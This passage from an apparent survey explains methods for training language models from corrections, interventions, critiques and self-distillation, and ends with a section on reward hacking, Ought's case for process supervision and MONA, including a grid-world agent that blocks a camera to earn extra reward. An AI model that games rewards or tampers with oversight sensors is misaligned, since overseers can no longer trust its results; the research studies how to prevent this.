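where α is a positive constant. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + α, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs α. With these changes the model became better at correcting itself in mathematics and programming.

A program chose the mistakes in Ye and colleagues' training data at random, but the mismatch between the recorded mistakes and those the model was currently making didn't hurt their results. This is probably because the program chose from every quantity that wasn't ready to be computed, so the model had seen corrections of mistakes like the ones it later made. A collection of real attempts covers far fewer possible mistakes.

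### When wrong solutions do harm

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong solutions without corrections. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to grade-school problems, then trained it with GRPO. They prompted it to solve each problem in several ways, such as working backward or splitting the problem into parts. Fine-tuning helped when they kept only solutions with the right answer. With 16 approaches to each training problem, the model after GRPO solved an average of 48.1% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 44.2% without the fine-tuning.

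Varied solutions helped more than additional problems. With 7,408 solutions in total, 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than one solution to each of 7,408 problems. This fits what Joshi and He found about varied edits.

RRV and colleagues then asked whether the variety would help even if the solutions were wrong. They repeated the preparation with solutions that followed the same approaches but ended in wrong answers. After GRPO, these models did worse than models with no preparation on all six benchmarks, and adding more approaches didn't help.

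This result is compatible with the retry experiments, where masking the mistakes was unnecessary. Both kinds of training made some wrong words more likely. But in retry data a mistake is always followed by a marker for going back and a correct step, whereas the wrong solutions of RRV and colleagues continue with reasoning that relies on the mistake, up to a false answer. Fine-tuning on those solutions therefore trained the model to carry on after an error. The experiment is evidence against imitating uncorrected failures, but not against training on corrections or contrasting a failed step with a better one.

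Adding a correction isn't enough to make good training data if the supposed mistake was sound, as the results with fake mistakes at a rate of 0.5 showed. Finding errors reliably therefore matters more for corrections than for step labels. A wrong correction gives the model a replacement to copy, in addition to misleading it about a line it has written, as a wrong step label would.

The mistake must also be one that the learner might make. Winston said in the lecture that a teacher's response should depend on what the student already knows. A slip in something familiar needs only a reminder, and an error that depends on material far ahead can wait. An explanation is most useful for a mistake at the edge of the student's knowledge. As a model improves, more of the corrections in a fixed dataset address mistakes the model no longer makes, and its new mistakes have no corrections.

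## Stepping in at the first mistake

One way to keep corrections up to date is to collect them as the learner makes mistakes. Robotics researchers did this long before anyone tried it on reasoning in language models. They had found that a machine trained only on an expert's perfect runs hasn't learned how to recover from its first mistake.

### Why copying perfect runs fails

Suppose a program learns to steer a racing kart from recordings of an expert driver, by predicting what the expert would do with the same view of the track. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge. The expert never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and its next action is likely to be wrong as well.

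*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the damage with a simple model. At each step the learner has a probability ε of making its first mistake, and after that it is completely lost. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 of them. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore the sum, over every t from 1 to T, of

ε × (1 − ε)^(t − 1) × (T − t + 1).

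This is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. With ε = 0.001, the learner gets on average about 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps on the same tasks.

Recording more flawless runs may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in a racing game whose track floats in space. The program kept falling off no matter how many laps they recorded, because most of the laps were alike. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The program trained to imitate the expert sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, since it had never seen how to get unstuck.

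### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the trainer fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every state that the policy visited, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The trainer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
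5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

With one lap of driving per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

The guarantee for DAgger is about the average total cost J, where each step costs between 0 and 1 and lower is better. One of the policies it produces satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε_N + a constant.

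- T is the number of steps in the task.
- N is the number of rounds, which must grow roughly in proportion to u × T.
- ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states visited during those rounds.
- u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

For plain copying, the corresponding bound is J(expert) + T²ε. DAgger replaces one factor of T with u. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the added term grows in proportion to T, but if one mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The theorem also requires an expert who can respond in any state the learner reaches, a strongly convex training loss, and unlimited attempts in each round. With limited attempts, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee rises to about u²T².

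Language models may suffer less from compounding errors than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying an expert with the log-probability objective of supervised fine-tuning. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that one policy covers all the steps, and that the expert's policy is among the M policies the learner can choose from. After n demonstrations, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about R × log M ÷ n, where R is the largest possible total reward. For a pass-or-fail reward R is 1, so the bound does not depend on the length of the task. They also proved that consulting the expert during learning cannot improve on this bound without further assumptions.

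A small model that learns from human-written solutions may be unable to reproduce the author's reasoning, which would violate the third assumption. Robots face a worse problem because their actions are continuous quantities such as angles and forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable.

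### Letting a person take over

DAgger requires the expert to label every state, including the many where the learner was doing fine. In human-gated versions, a person watches the robot and takes the controls only when something goes wrong.

A few such takeovers can substantially improve a model's performance. Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, corrected a two-armed robot in ten episodes of packing a toolbox, and its success rate, measured over 30 trials, rose from 13% to 80%. Fine-tuning the whole model on complete demonstrations raised it to 63%. Corrections did as well as or better than demonstrations on six of the other seven tasks, and slightly worse on stacking wooden blocks.

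How the robot stores a correction also matters, because correcting one task can harm many others if training changes the model too much. Murray and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a small network to steer it. In simulation, corrections on a hammering task raised success from 40% to 84%, while average success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 88%. When they used the same kind of corrections to adjust the model's weights with LoRA, success on hammering rose to 68%, but average success on the other tasks fell to 30%. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations reduced that average to 2%.

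Robotics researchers disagree about how much of a corrected run to keep. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), operators moved the robot back to a familiar position, completed the current part of the task, and then ended the episode. With five hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. Ending the episode after the takeover worked better than letting the robot carry on. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports the opposite for folding boxes and hanging jackets, where training on complete corrected runs led to 79.8% average progress through the task, compared with 69.8% for training on the takeovers alone. That robot started at 6.8%, so it probably still had to learn the later stages.

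### Interventions that a language model writes for itself

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics by having a 4-billion-parameter model correct its own attempts. Their method, Intervention Training (InT), first shows the model a problem, a reference solution and its own failed attempt, divided into numbered steps. The model checks each step against the reference and looks for the first critical error, meaning one that derails the reasoning and is not corrected in later steps. It then writes a single replacement step, worded as the solver would write it.

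Comparing two solutions is easier than finding one, so a model can compare solutions to problems it cannot solve. The errors it has to find often come late in the solution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first errors in failed attempts, more than 60% came after the 50th step.

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the interventions on 334 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 tries. They had the model continue from different starting points and counted the problems it solved at least once.

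| What the model continued from | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| The sound steps | 31 | 0.0726% |
| The sound steps and the original error | 29 | 0.0713% |
| The sound steps and an intervention written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| The sound steps and an intervention written with it | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, but with a larger model writing the intervention | 101 | 2.87% |

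(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but 40 solved problems at a success rate of 0.0984% would need at least 122, so the real number was probably 128.)

Replacing the error raised the success rate about 22-fold, whereas removing it and letting the model try again made almost no difference. As in the handshake example, knowing where the error was did not help the model find a better step. Knowing the location helped more in an earlier experiment, in which Gemini located the errors in a smaller model's failed attempts at 235 other problems. The smaller model solved 98 of them from scratch, 120 when it restarted just before the error, and 145 with an intervention. Gemini probably located errors more reliably, and the problems were easier.

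Some of the 22-fold increase may come from interventions that reveal too much. In one sample problem, the task is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The model had wrongly concluded that the number must be infinite. The intervention suggested using only 0s and 1s, and said that one such sequence has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k. For k = 2,025, this gives the answer, 2,026. The intervention did not break the rule against including the final answer, because it never stated the number itself.

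### Training on the interventions

The model must eventually reason well without a reference solution, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the interventions. They started with about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 where at least one continuation from the intervention reached the right answer. They compared several choices of training text on a separate set of 235 problems.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved | Success rate |
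|---|---|---|
| Sound steps and intervention | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including interventions that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| Intervention without the sound steps | 162 | 2.87% |
| Sound steps, intervention and the rest of the successful solution | 111 | 2.31% |

The sound steps matter because each intervention is written for a particular line of reasoning. If the model starts differently after training, it will make other mistakes and the intervention won't apply. The result in the last row is more surprising, because the extra text was correct and the model had written it. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a complete solution narrows the range of continuations the model tries.

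After fine-tuning, they trained the model with GRPO for 400 steps. The model failed every attempt on fewer of the hard problems than it did without the fine-tuning. The table compares this fine-tuning with other ways of preparing the same model. Scores on two of the four test sets measure success on a single attempt, and scores on the other two measure success on at least one of eight attempts.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets | Training problems |
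|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Outcome rewards only | 23.5% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Reference solutions, then outcome rewards | 11.6% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Complete rewritten solutions, then outcome rewards | 15.5% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Interventions, then outcome rewards | 25.6% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, but outcome rewards alone account for almost 12 of them. Interventions added 2.2 points on that benchmark and an average of 3.0 across the four test sets, compared with 15.4 on the training problems, so most of their benefit did not carry over to the tests. The IMO-AnswerBench test used only 40 hand-picked problems, which makes 2.2 points less than one problem. The researchers chose their training problems from a pool that included the benchmark's other 360, so this was not a test on an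 unfamiliar kind of problem.

The comparison with rewritten solutions is better evidence for small corrections. The same model was given its own failed attempt and the same kind of reference solution, and either rewrote everything or replaced a single step. Replacing a single step led to an average score 6.2 points higher. Training on the reference solutions left the model worse than no training. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to how unlikely each kind of text was under the model. Interventions were usually under 200 tokens, while complete attempts averaged nearly 7,000, so most of the text in the intervention data was the model's own. Training on unlikely text changes the model more, and the resulting model made more random choices when GRPO began.

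None of the comparisons used a process reward model. The researchers say that no good one existed for their model and that training one would have been expensive. Their results therefore show that interventions beat several other uses of a reference solution, but not that they beat step labels.

### Rescuing failures near the end

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Recycling Failures*. Their method, SCOPE, works during outcome-reward training. It uses the 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels to find the first step in each failed attempt at a problem that scores below 0.5. SCOPE then picks a failed attempt of typical length in which a large portion comes before that step. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, is given that portion and the correct answer, and writes the rest of the solution. GRPO treats the repaired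 attempt as a success.

The learner doesn't continue the solution on its own, so this is a correction rather than an intervention. SCOPE requires at least two failures in a group, because repairing the only one would leave GRPO with no failed attempt to compare with the successful ones.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy |
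|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | 39.2% |
| Outcome rewards plus step scores | 37.7% |
| Complete solutions from a stronger model in place of failures | 43.4% |
| SCOPE with a weaker model writing the repairs | 44.6% |
| SCOPE | 46.6% |

Step scores thus did slight harm as a reward but helped in deciding where a correction should begin. These results don't show how much the choice of location contributed by itself, because SCOPE also brings in solutions from DeepSeek-R1. But imitating that model is not enough to explain the gain, since fine-tuning on its solutions before outcome-reward training reached only 42.0%. The figure for complete solutions is less informative than it looks, because it matches, benchmark by benchmark, the scores that Ren and colleagues list for LUFFY, a separate method that may differ from SCOPE in other ways.

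Ren and colleagues also measured what share of failures were almost right. A failed attempt with N steps, the first K of them correct, counts towards "near-miss@k" if N − K ≤ k. The handshake near miss has N = 3 and K = 2, so it counts even for k = 1. Throughout training, a smaller share of failures met this test under SCOPE than under GRPO, for k = 1, 2 and 3. Since the measure covers only failures, a higher success rate alone cannot explain the difference. They take it as a sign that the model wastes less of its sound reasoning.

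Solution length may be a simpler explanation. Models trained with SCOPE wrote much longer solutions, and a mistake four-fifths of the way through a long solution is more steps from the end than one at the same point in a short solution. The measure also excludes many near misses in the broader sense. A 20-step solution with one mistake at step 5 has N − K = 16, even if correcting that step would fix everything after it.

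SCOPE trains on everything from the first error to the final answer, which Yang and colleagues found harmful. The two results may be compatible, because SCOPE mixes one repaired attempt with the model's own attempts in each group, whereas InT trains the model to imitate corrections in a separate, earlier stage. Neither team tested the other's setup.

### Who can intervene when there is no reference solution

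InT depends heavily on reference solutions. Interventions raised the number of solved problems from 40 to 80 when the model could consult a reference solution, but only to 47 when it couldn't. Gemini wrote the reference solutions for problems that came without one, although Yang and colleagues stress that their method never relies on a larger model. A stronger model can write these solutions only for problems it can solve. In their earlier experiment, Gemini solved 16% of the 472 problems that the smaller model had failed to solve.

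If only the final answer is known, a stronger model can work towards it from the correct steps, as in SCOPE. A model that sometimes succeeds could also use one of its own correct solutions as the reference, but this wouldn't help with problems it has never solved. If the answer is unknown too, trainers can't check whether an intervention worked and have to rely on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

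In robot training, the one who steps in is usually a person, and the amount of work can fall quickly. On one task in *Recova* (2026), a person had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a learned model of task progress to decide when to call for help, so the person doesn't have to watch all the time. But Murray and colleagues point out that such methods improve behaviour only in situations where someone has supplied corrections, and that the robot may also learn that person's biases.

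DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert, so at best it ensures performance close to the expert's. Outcome rewards don't have this limit, because a program can check an answer that no available expert could have found. This is a good reason to follow interventions with outcome-reward training, as InT does, when the learner may become better than whoever corrects it.

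## Turning written feedback into a signal for each word

Written feedback helps a model only while it is in the prompt. After reading "12 counts each handshake twice", a model may well correct its answer from 12 to 6, but it won't have a remark like that on the next counting problem. Self-distillation trains the model to respond without the feedback as it would with it. The feedback can be an error message, a critique or a full solution, and it doesn't have to be converted into a score first.

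### One attempt, scored twice

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem without any feedback.
2. A program, a person or another model supplies the feedback.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes through the old attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without feedback towards its probabilities with feedback.

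The model is the student in step 1 and the teacher in step 3. Step 4 holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, because otherwise training could close the gap by making the model ignore the feedback.

A word's advantage is the log of its probability with the feedback minus the log of its probability without it. The table shows this calculation for two words from the handshake near miss, using invented probabilities.

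| Word | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" in "each person shakes hands with 3 others" | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 |
| "12" in "So there are 12 handshakes" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |

GRPO gave both words an advantage of −0.6 in the earlier example. Self-distillation can also reward words that the attempt doesn't contain. If the remark raises the probability of "6" after "So there are" from 0.10 to 0.80, "6" has an advantage of about +2.1 and training makes it more likely, whereas a step label could only have discouraged "12".

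This works only if the model can use the feedback. If it doesn't understand the remark about double counting, the two sets of probabilities will be almost the same and the model will learn almost nothing.

### Learning from error messages

Programming supplies feedback automatically, since a crash produces a message with the type of error and the line where it happened. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used such messages in a method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). The teacher sees the message and, if another attempt at the same problem succeeded, that attempt too.

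On 131 competition programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. The evaluation ran extra tests on the same problems used in training, so these figures don't measure accuracy on new problems.

Hübotter and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the content of the feedback or from having a separate advantage for each word. They gave every word in an attempt that attempt's average advantage. This still beat GRPO, but separate advantages did better, so both contributed.

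They then varied what the teacher saw, in shorter training runs.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding error messages to successful attempts did not make the teacher more accurate, but the student gained almost six points. A teacher's own accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from it. Showing the teacher the failed attempt made it more likely to repeat the failure.

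On science questions and tool use, the only outside feedback was a pass-or-fail mark, so the teacher received just the successful attempts. Across two models and five subjects, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. The largest gap was in chemistry, where one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, SDPO did worse than GRPO with both models. Both methods had the same kind of information here, so SDPO's overall lead suggests that GRPO doesn't use all the information in outcome labels.

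SDPO's lead over GRPO was clear in larger models and slight in small ones, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model learned less from SDPO than from GRPO. SDPO also helped on nine problems that the 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved. Training on one problem at a time, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from such a problem before any attempt succeeds, because it uses the error messages.

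A model may still learn very little from error messages alone. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed one attempt per problem at a time, so the teacher had no successful attempts from the same group to look at. One task was to write programs in an unfamiliar language to check a tape of coloured symbols for a pattern. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 0.4% of the test problems before training and 1.0% after SDPO. Their method, RESD, has the model diagnose each failure in writing and keep a list of lessons and past solutions for the teacher to read. Trained this way, the model solved 35.8%.

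In one case, the program had to accept any tape containing BRBR but rejected GBRBR because it started with G. The test results showed only that the program failed, so the model had to work out why. It identified the faulty instruction and added a rule to the list: skip symbols that aren't part of the pattern. The next program skipped them but got stuck in a loop when the tape ran out. The model added a second rule, and the program after that passed every test.

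RESD improved faster than GRPO at first, even though it used one attempt per problem and GRPO used eight. But its accuracy on a task about simulating bouncing objects fell after about 60 updates. The researchers suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common.

How fast the teacher changes also matters. Hübotter and colleagues got their best results when the teacher changed slowly to follow the student. When it changed as fast as the student, training eventually diverged. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found that on chemistry questions a frozen teacher worked best, and the fastest-changing teacher left the model worse than before training.

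### Learning from a critic's comments

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter model criticise an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts. They turned the critiques into training signals in two ways.

In the first, RLTF-SD, the smaller model reads the critique and writes a second attempt. Training then treats that text as a first answer to the original question and adjusts its probability by

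reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts.

If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. GRPO would give each revision zero, because it would compare the revisions only with one another. Every word in a revision has the same weight, so the critique affects training through what the model writes next, without marking individual words.

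In the second, RLTF-FM, the model learns to predict the critique alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. It therefore learns from every word of the critique, as in the critique fine-tuning described earlier.

The table shows scores on first attempts, with no critique available.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and second attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
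| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Simply letting the model see critiques during GRPO taught it to use them, but on most tasks this didn't improve its first attempts, which it makes without a critique. The new methods gained most on puzzles that closely resembled the training puzzles and only a few points in mathematics.

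When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence stating whether the answer was correct, RLTF-SD did worse on both tasks they tried. This is better evidence for the value of critiques than the comparison with GRPO, because the model still wrote second attempts and the training method stayed the same. Some of the value may have come from the critic being much more capable than the model being trained, since a critique can pass on knowledge the smaller model lacks.

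### Critiques compared with reference solutions

Kara and Ersoy's experiment, introduced in the first section, tests the form of the feedback more directly. A frozen 32-billion-parameter critic wrote the critiques using the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copied the steps before the first error, replaced the faulty step in the student's notation, and continued to the answer. If the whole attempt was right, the critic copied it in full.

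They tested the student on 30 problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Both kinds of feedback lead to the right answer, but a reference solution also penalises correct words that it doesn't use. Suppose the reference counts the handshakes as 3 + 2 + 1. A model that has just read it will probably begin with "The first person", so it gives a lower probability to "Each", the first word of "Each person shakes hands with 3 others". If that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.10 (again invented figures), the word's advantage is −1.6, although the sentence is true. Kara and Ersoy found negative advantages across almost all of an attempt that had reached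 the right answer. With the critique, the advantages were positive, because the teacher had just read the same steps in the same words.

The critic has to stop copying the attempt before it reaches the error. When the critic quoted a faulty step and then corrected it, the teacher tended to repeat the faulty version, and nearly all the advantages became positive. When the critic called a step correct without copying it, the words in that step received negative advantages. The researchers attribute both effects to language models' tendency to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the prompt. This tendency probably also explains why showing SDPO's teacher the failed attempt did harm.

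Two of the published critiques contain mistakes. In one case, the student was asked how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has and answered "infinitely many". That is right for integers, but the reference answer of 127 counts only non-negative solutions, so the critic marked a sound step as an error. In the other, the student had to find every function satisfying an equation and correctly concluded that the only one is f(n) = 1. Its argument for ruling out the others depends on a false claim about logarithms, yet the critic marked every step correct. A critique like that reinforces the false claim along with the rest of the solution, as an outcome label would.

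The experiment was also small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 282 problems. The critique's lead over the reference solution was 19 more correct attempts out of 360. For each method and measure, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the test problems, which tends to inflate results. The lead over GRPO was 16 points at the best checkpoints but only about 8 at the end of training. A much larger critic also had to write new feedback for every attempt, while a reference solution can be reused.

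In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving a teacher less information also keeps it from favoring one derivation. They replaced reference solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens, such as the name of a method or the type of problem. On contest mathematics, the best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Giving the teacher only the final answer worked about as well as giving it the full solution. Each raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by a little over 3 points.

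With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the size Kara and Ersoy used, the full solution worked best and the answer alone was 1.8 points behind. Larger models may be able to work out the missing steps themselves, so detailed critiques might help them less. Tian and colleagues did not test critiques, so this is a guess. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites other studies that found gains without giving the teacher a solution to the problem at hand. Some of the benefit of self-distillation evidently doesn't come from detailed information about the student's mistakes.

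### When moving towards a better teacher lowers the reward

Even with good feedback, the student can get worse on its way towards the teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show this with a choice between three actions. SDPO's basic objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence, the sum over all actions of

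p_student × log(p_student ÷ p_teacher).

A small idealised step on this objective changes each probability by

−η × p_student × [log(p_student ÷ p_teacher) − D],

where η is the step size and D is the current divergence, about 0.77 in this example. Their remedy, DistIL, instead moves each probability directly towards the teacher's, by η × (p_teacher − p_student). The last two columns show the result of one step with η = 0.1.

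| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| **Average reward** | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it chooses the excellent action more often, but it also avoids the mediocre one. The reverse-KL step sharply lowers the probability of the mediocre action. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, because the change in each action's probability is proportional to the student's current probability of choosing it, and the student rarely chooses the excellent one. DistIL also makes the bad action more likely, but the excellent action gains enough probability to outweigh the harm.

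The drop in reward is temporary if the teacher stays fixed and the student can match it exactly. In this example, repeated small reverse-KL steps would lower the average reward to about 0.23 before raising it to the teacher's 0.325. But in SDPO the teacher is usually a slowly updated copy of the student, so a student that gets worse can make its teacher worse too.

Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO scores each word only by how much the student and teacher disagree at that word. An early word may show little disagreement but lead to a passage where they disagree strongly. DistIL therefore adds a term that makes a word less likely when larger disagreements follow it. In their two-step example, this makes the student less likely to choose the one opening move that leads to disagreement, and the average reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. It rises because the example rewards a different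 opening move. If the discouraged move were rewarded instead, the same training would lower the average from 1/3 to 1/5.

DistIL takes its name from distributional imitation learning. Like DAgger, it asks the teacher for guidance on states the student reaches, but the guidance is a full set of probabilities where available. At each word, it minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ p_teacher(word) × log p_student(word),

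summed over the possible next words. Because this can be estimated from sampled answers, the teacher can also be a person or a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

The method has two main guarantees. First, if the teacher's average reward is higher than the student's by Δ, a small enough step of size η raises the student's reward by about η × Δ, assuming the student can move in the teacher's direction and the states it visits stay fixed during the step. The second guarantee limits how far the student falls short of a fixed teacher after n rounds. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the teacher always makes the same choice in a given state, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes 4 times as many. The second guarantee also requires the student to keep giving reasonable probability to whatever the teacher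 might choose. Neither guarantees that the student will outperform its teacher, and the experiments use a different kind of step from the ones in the proofs.

The table compares average accuracy. The mathematics columns cover five test sets, after the models were trained on 738 problems chosen because a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve them in 512 attempts. OPSD is an earlier self-distillation method whose teacher is given a reference solution, as DistIL's is in the mathematics experiments.

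| Training | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B | Programming | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 28.4% | – | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 62.7% | 40.5% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| OPSD | – | – | – | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% | 48.2% | 58.5% | 68.0% |

GRPO changed nothing in mathematics because every attempt failed, making every advantage zero. Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions lowered the averages to 52.4% and 65.2%, much as Yang and colleagues found when they trained on reference solutions before outcome rewards. Self-distillation improved on both by using the solutions to judge the model's own attempts instead of training it to copy them.

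DistIL's lead over OPSD probably comes mostly from the term for later disagreements. Agrawal and colleagues say the OPSD baseline in these runs used forward KL, which has the same training effect on each word as DistIL's cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed. Removing the term for later disagreements also made DistIL worse on materials science questions. The three-action example explains a weakness of reverse KL, so it doesn't apply to Kara and Ersoy's training, which also used forward KL.

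## How models exploit step rewards and outcome rewards

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training raises its reward without getting better at the task. Rewarding results encourages this whenever a good result is easier to fake than to achieve. Some researchers have therefore argued that it is safer to supervise how a system reaches its results.

### The argument for supervising the process

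Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this argument in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Ought was a research organisation working on AI for tasks such as literature reviews. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on measures of whether things seem good.
2. Training pushes a system towards whatever raises the measure.
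3. A capable enough system will eventually find cases where tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions raises the measure more easily than doing the job.
4. People can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense separately, and judge each piece of work by whether it is the right thing to do, without waiting for results.
5. A system built from such pieces has no outcome measure to game.

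Stuhlmüller and Byun also point out that some results arrive too late to train on, such as the outcome of a 30-year forecast. But they concede that training a whole system on results can almost always improve any single metric, so developers will feel pressure to do it. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have already replaced more structured ones.

The fifth step depends on the judge understanding the work. A learned scorer's score is one more measure of whether things seem good, so the first three steps apply to it as well. The fifth step also requires that results play no part in training. Adding step rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't meet this requirement, because it still credits each of the model's steps with the rewards that come after it.

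### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how far that credit reaches. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) maximises only

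immediate reward + approval.

An overseer decides how much to approve of each action by estimating how much it helps with the rest of the task, without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. This is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, where two or more steps together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone.

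In the simplest test, an agent on a grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can score with both boxes if it uses one to block the camera. If blocking the camera takes ten extra moves, an agent that counts future rewards loses 0.10 to gain 1. MONA's approval was based on the value of an honest policy, which would gain nothing from those moves. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera.

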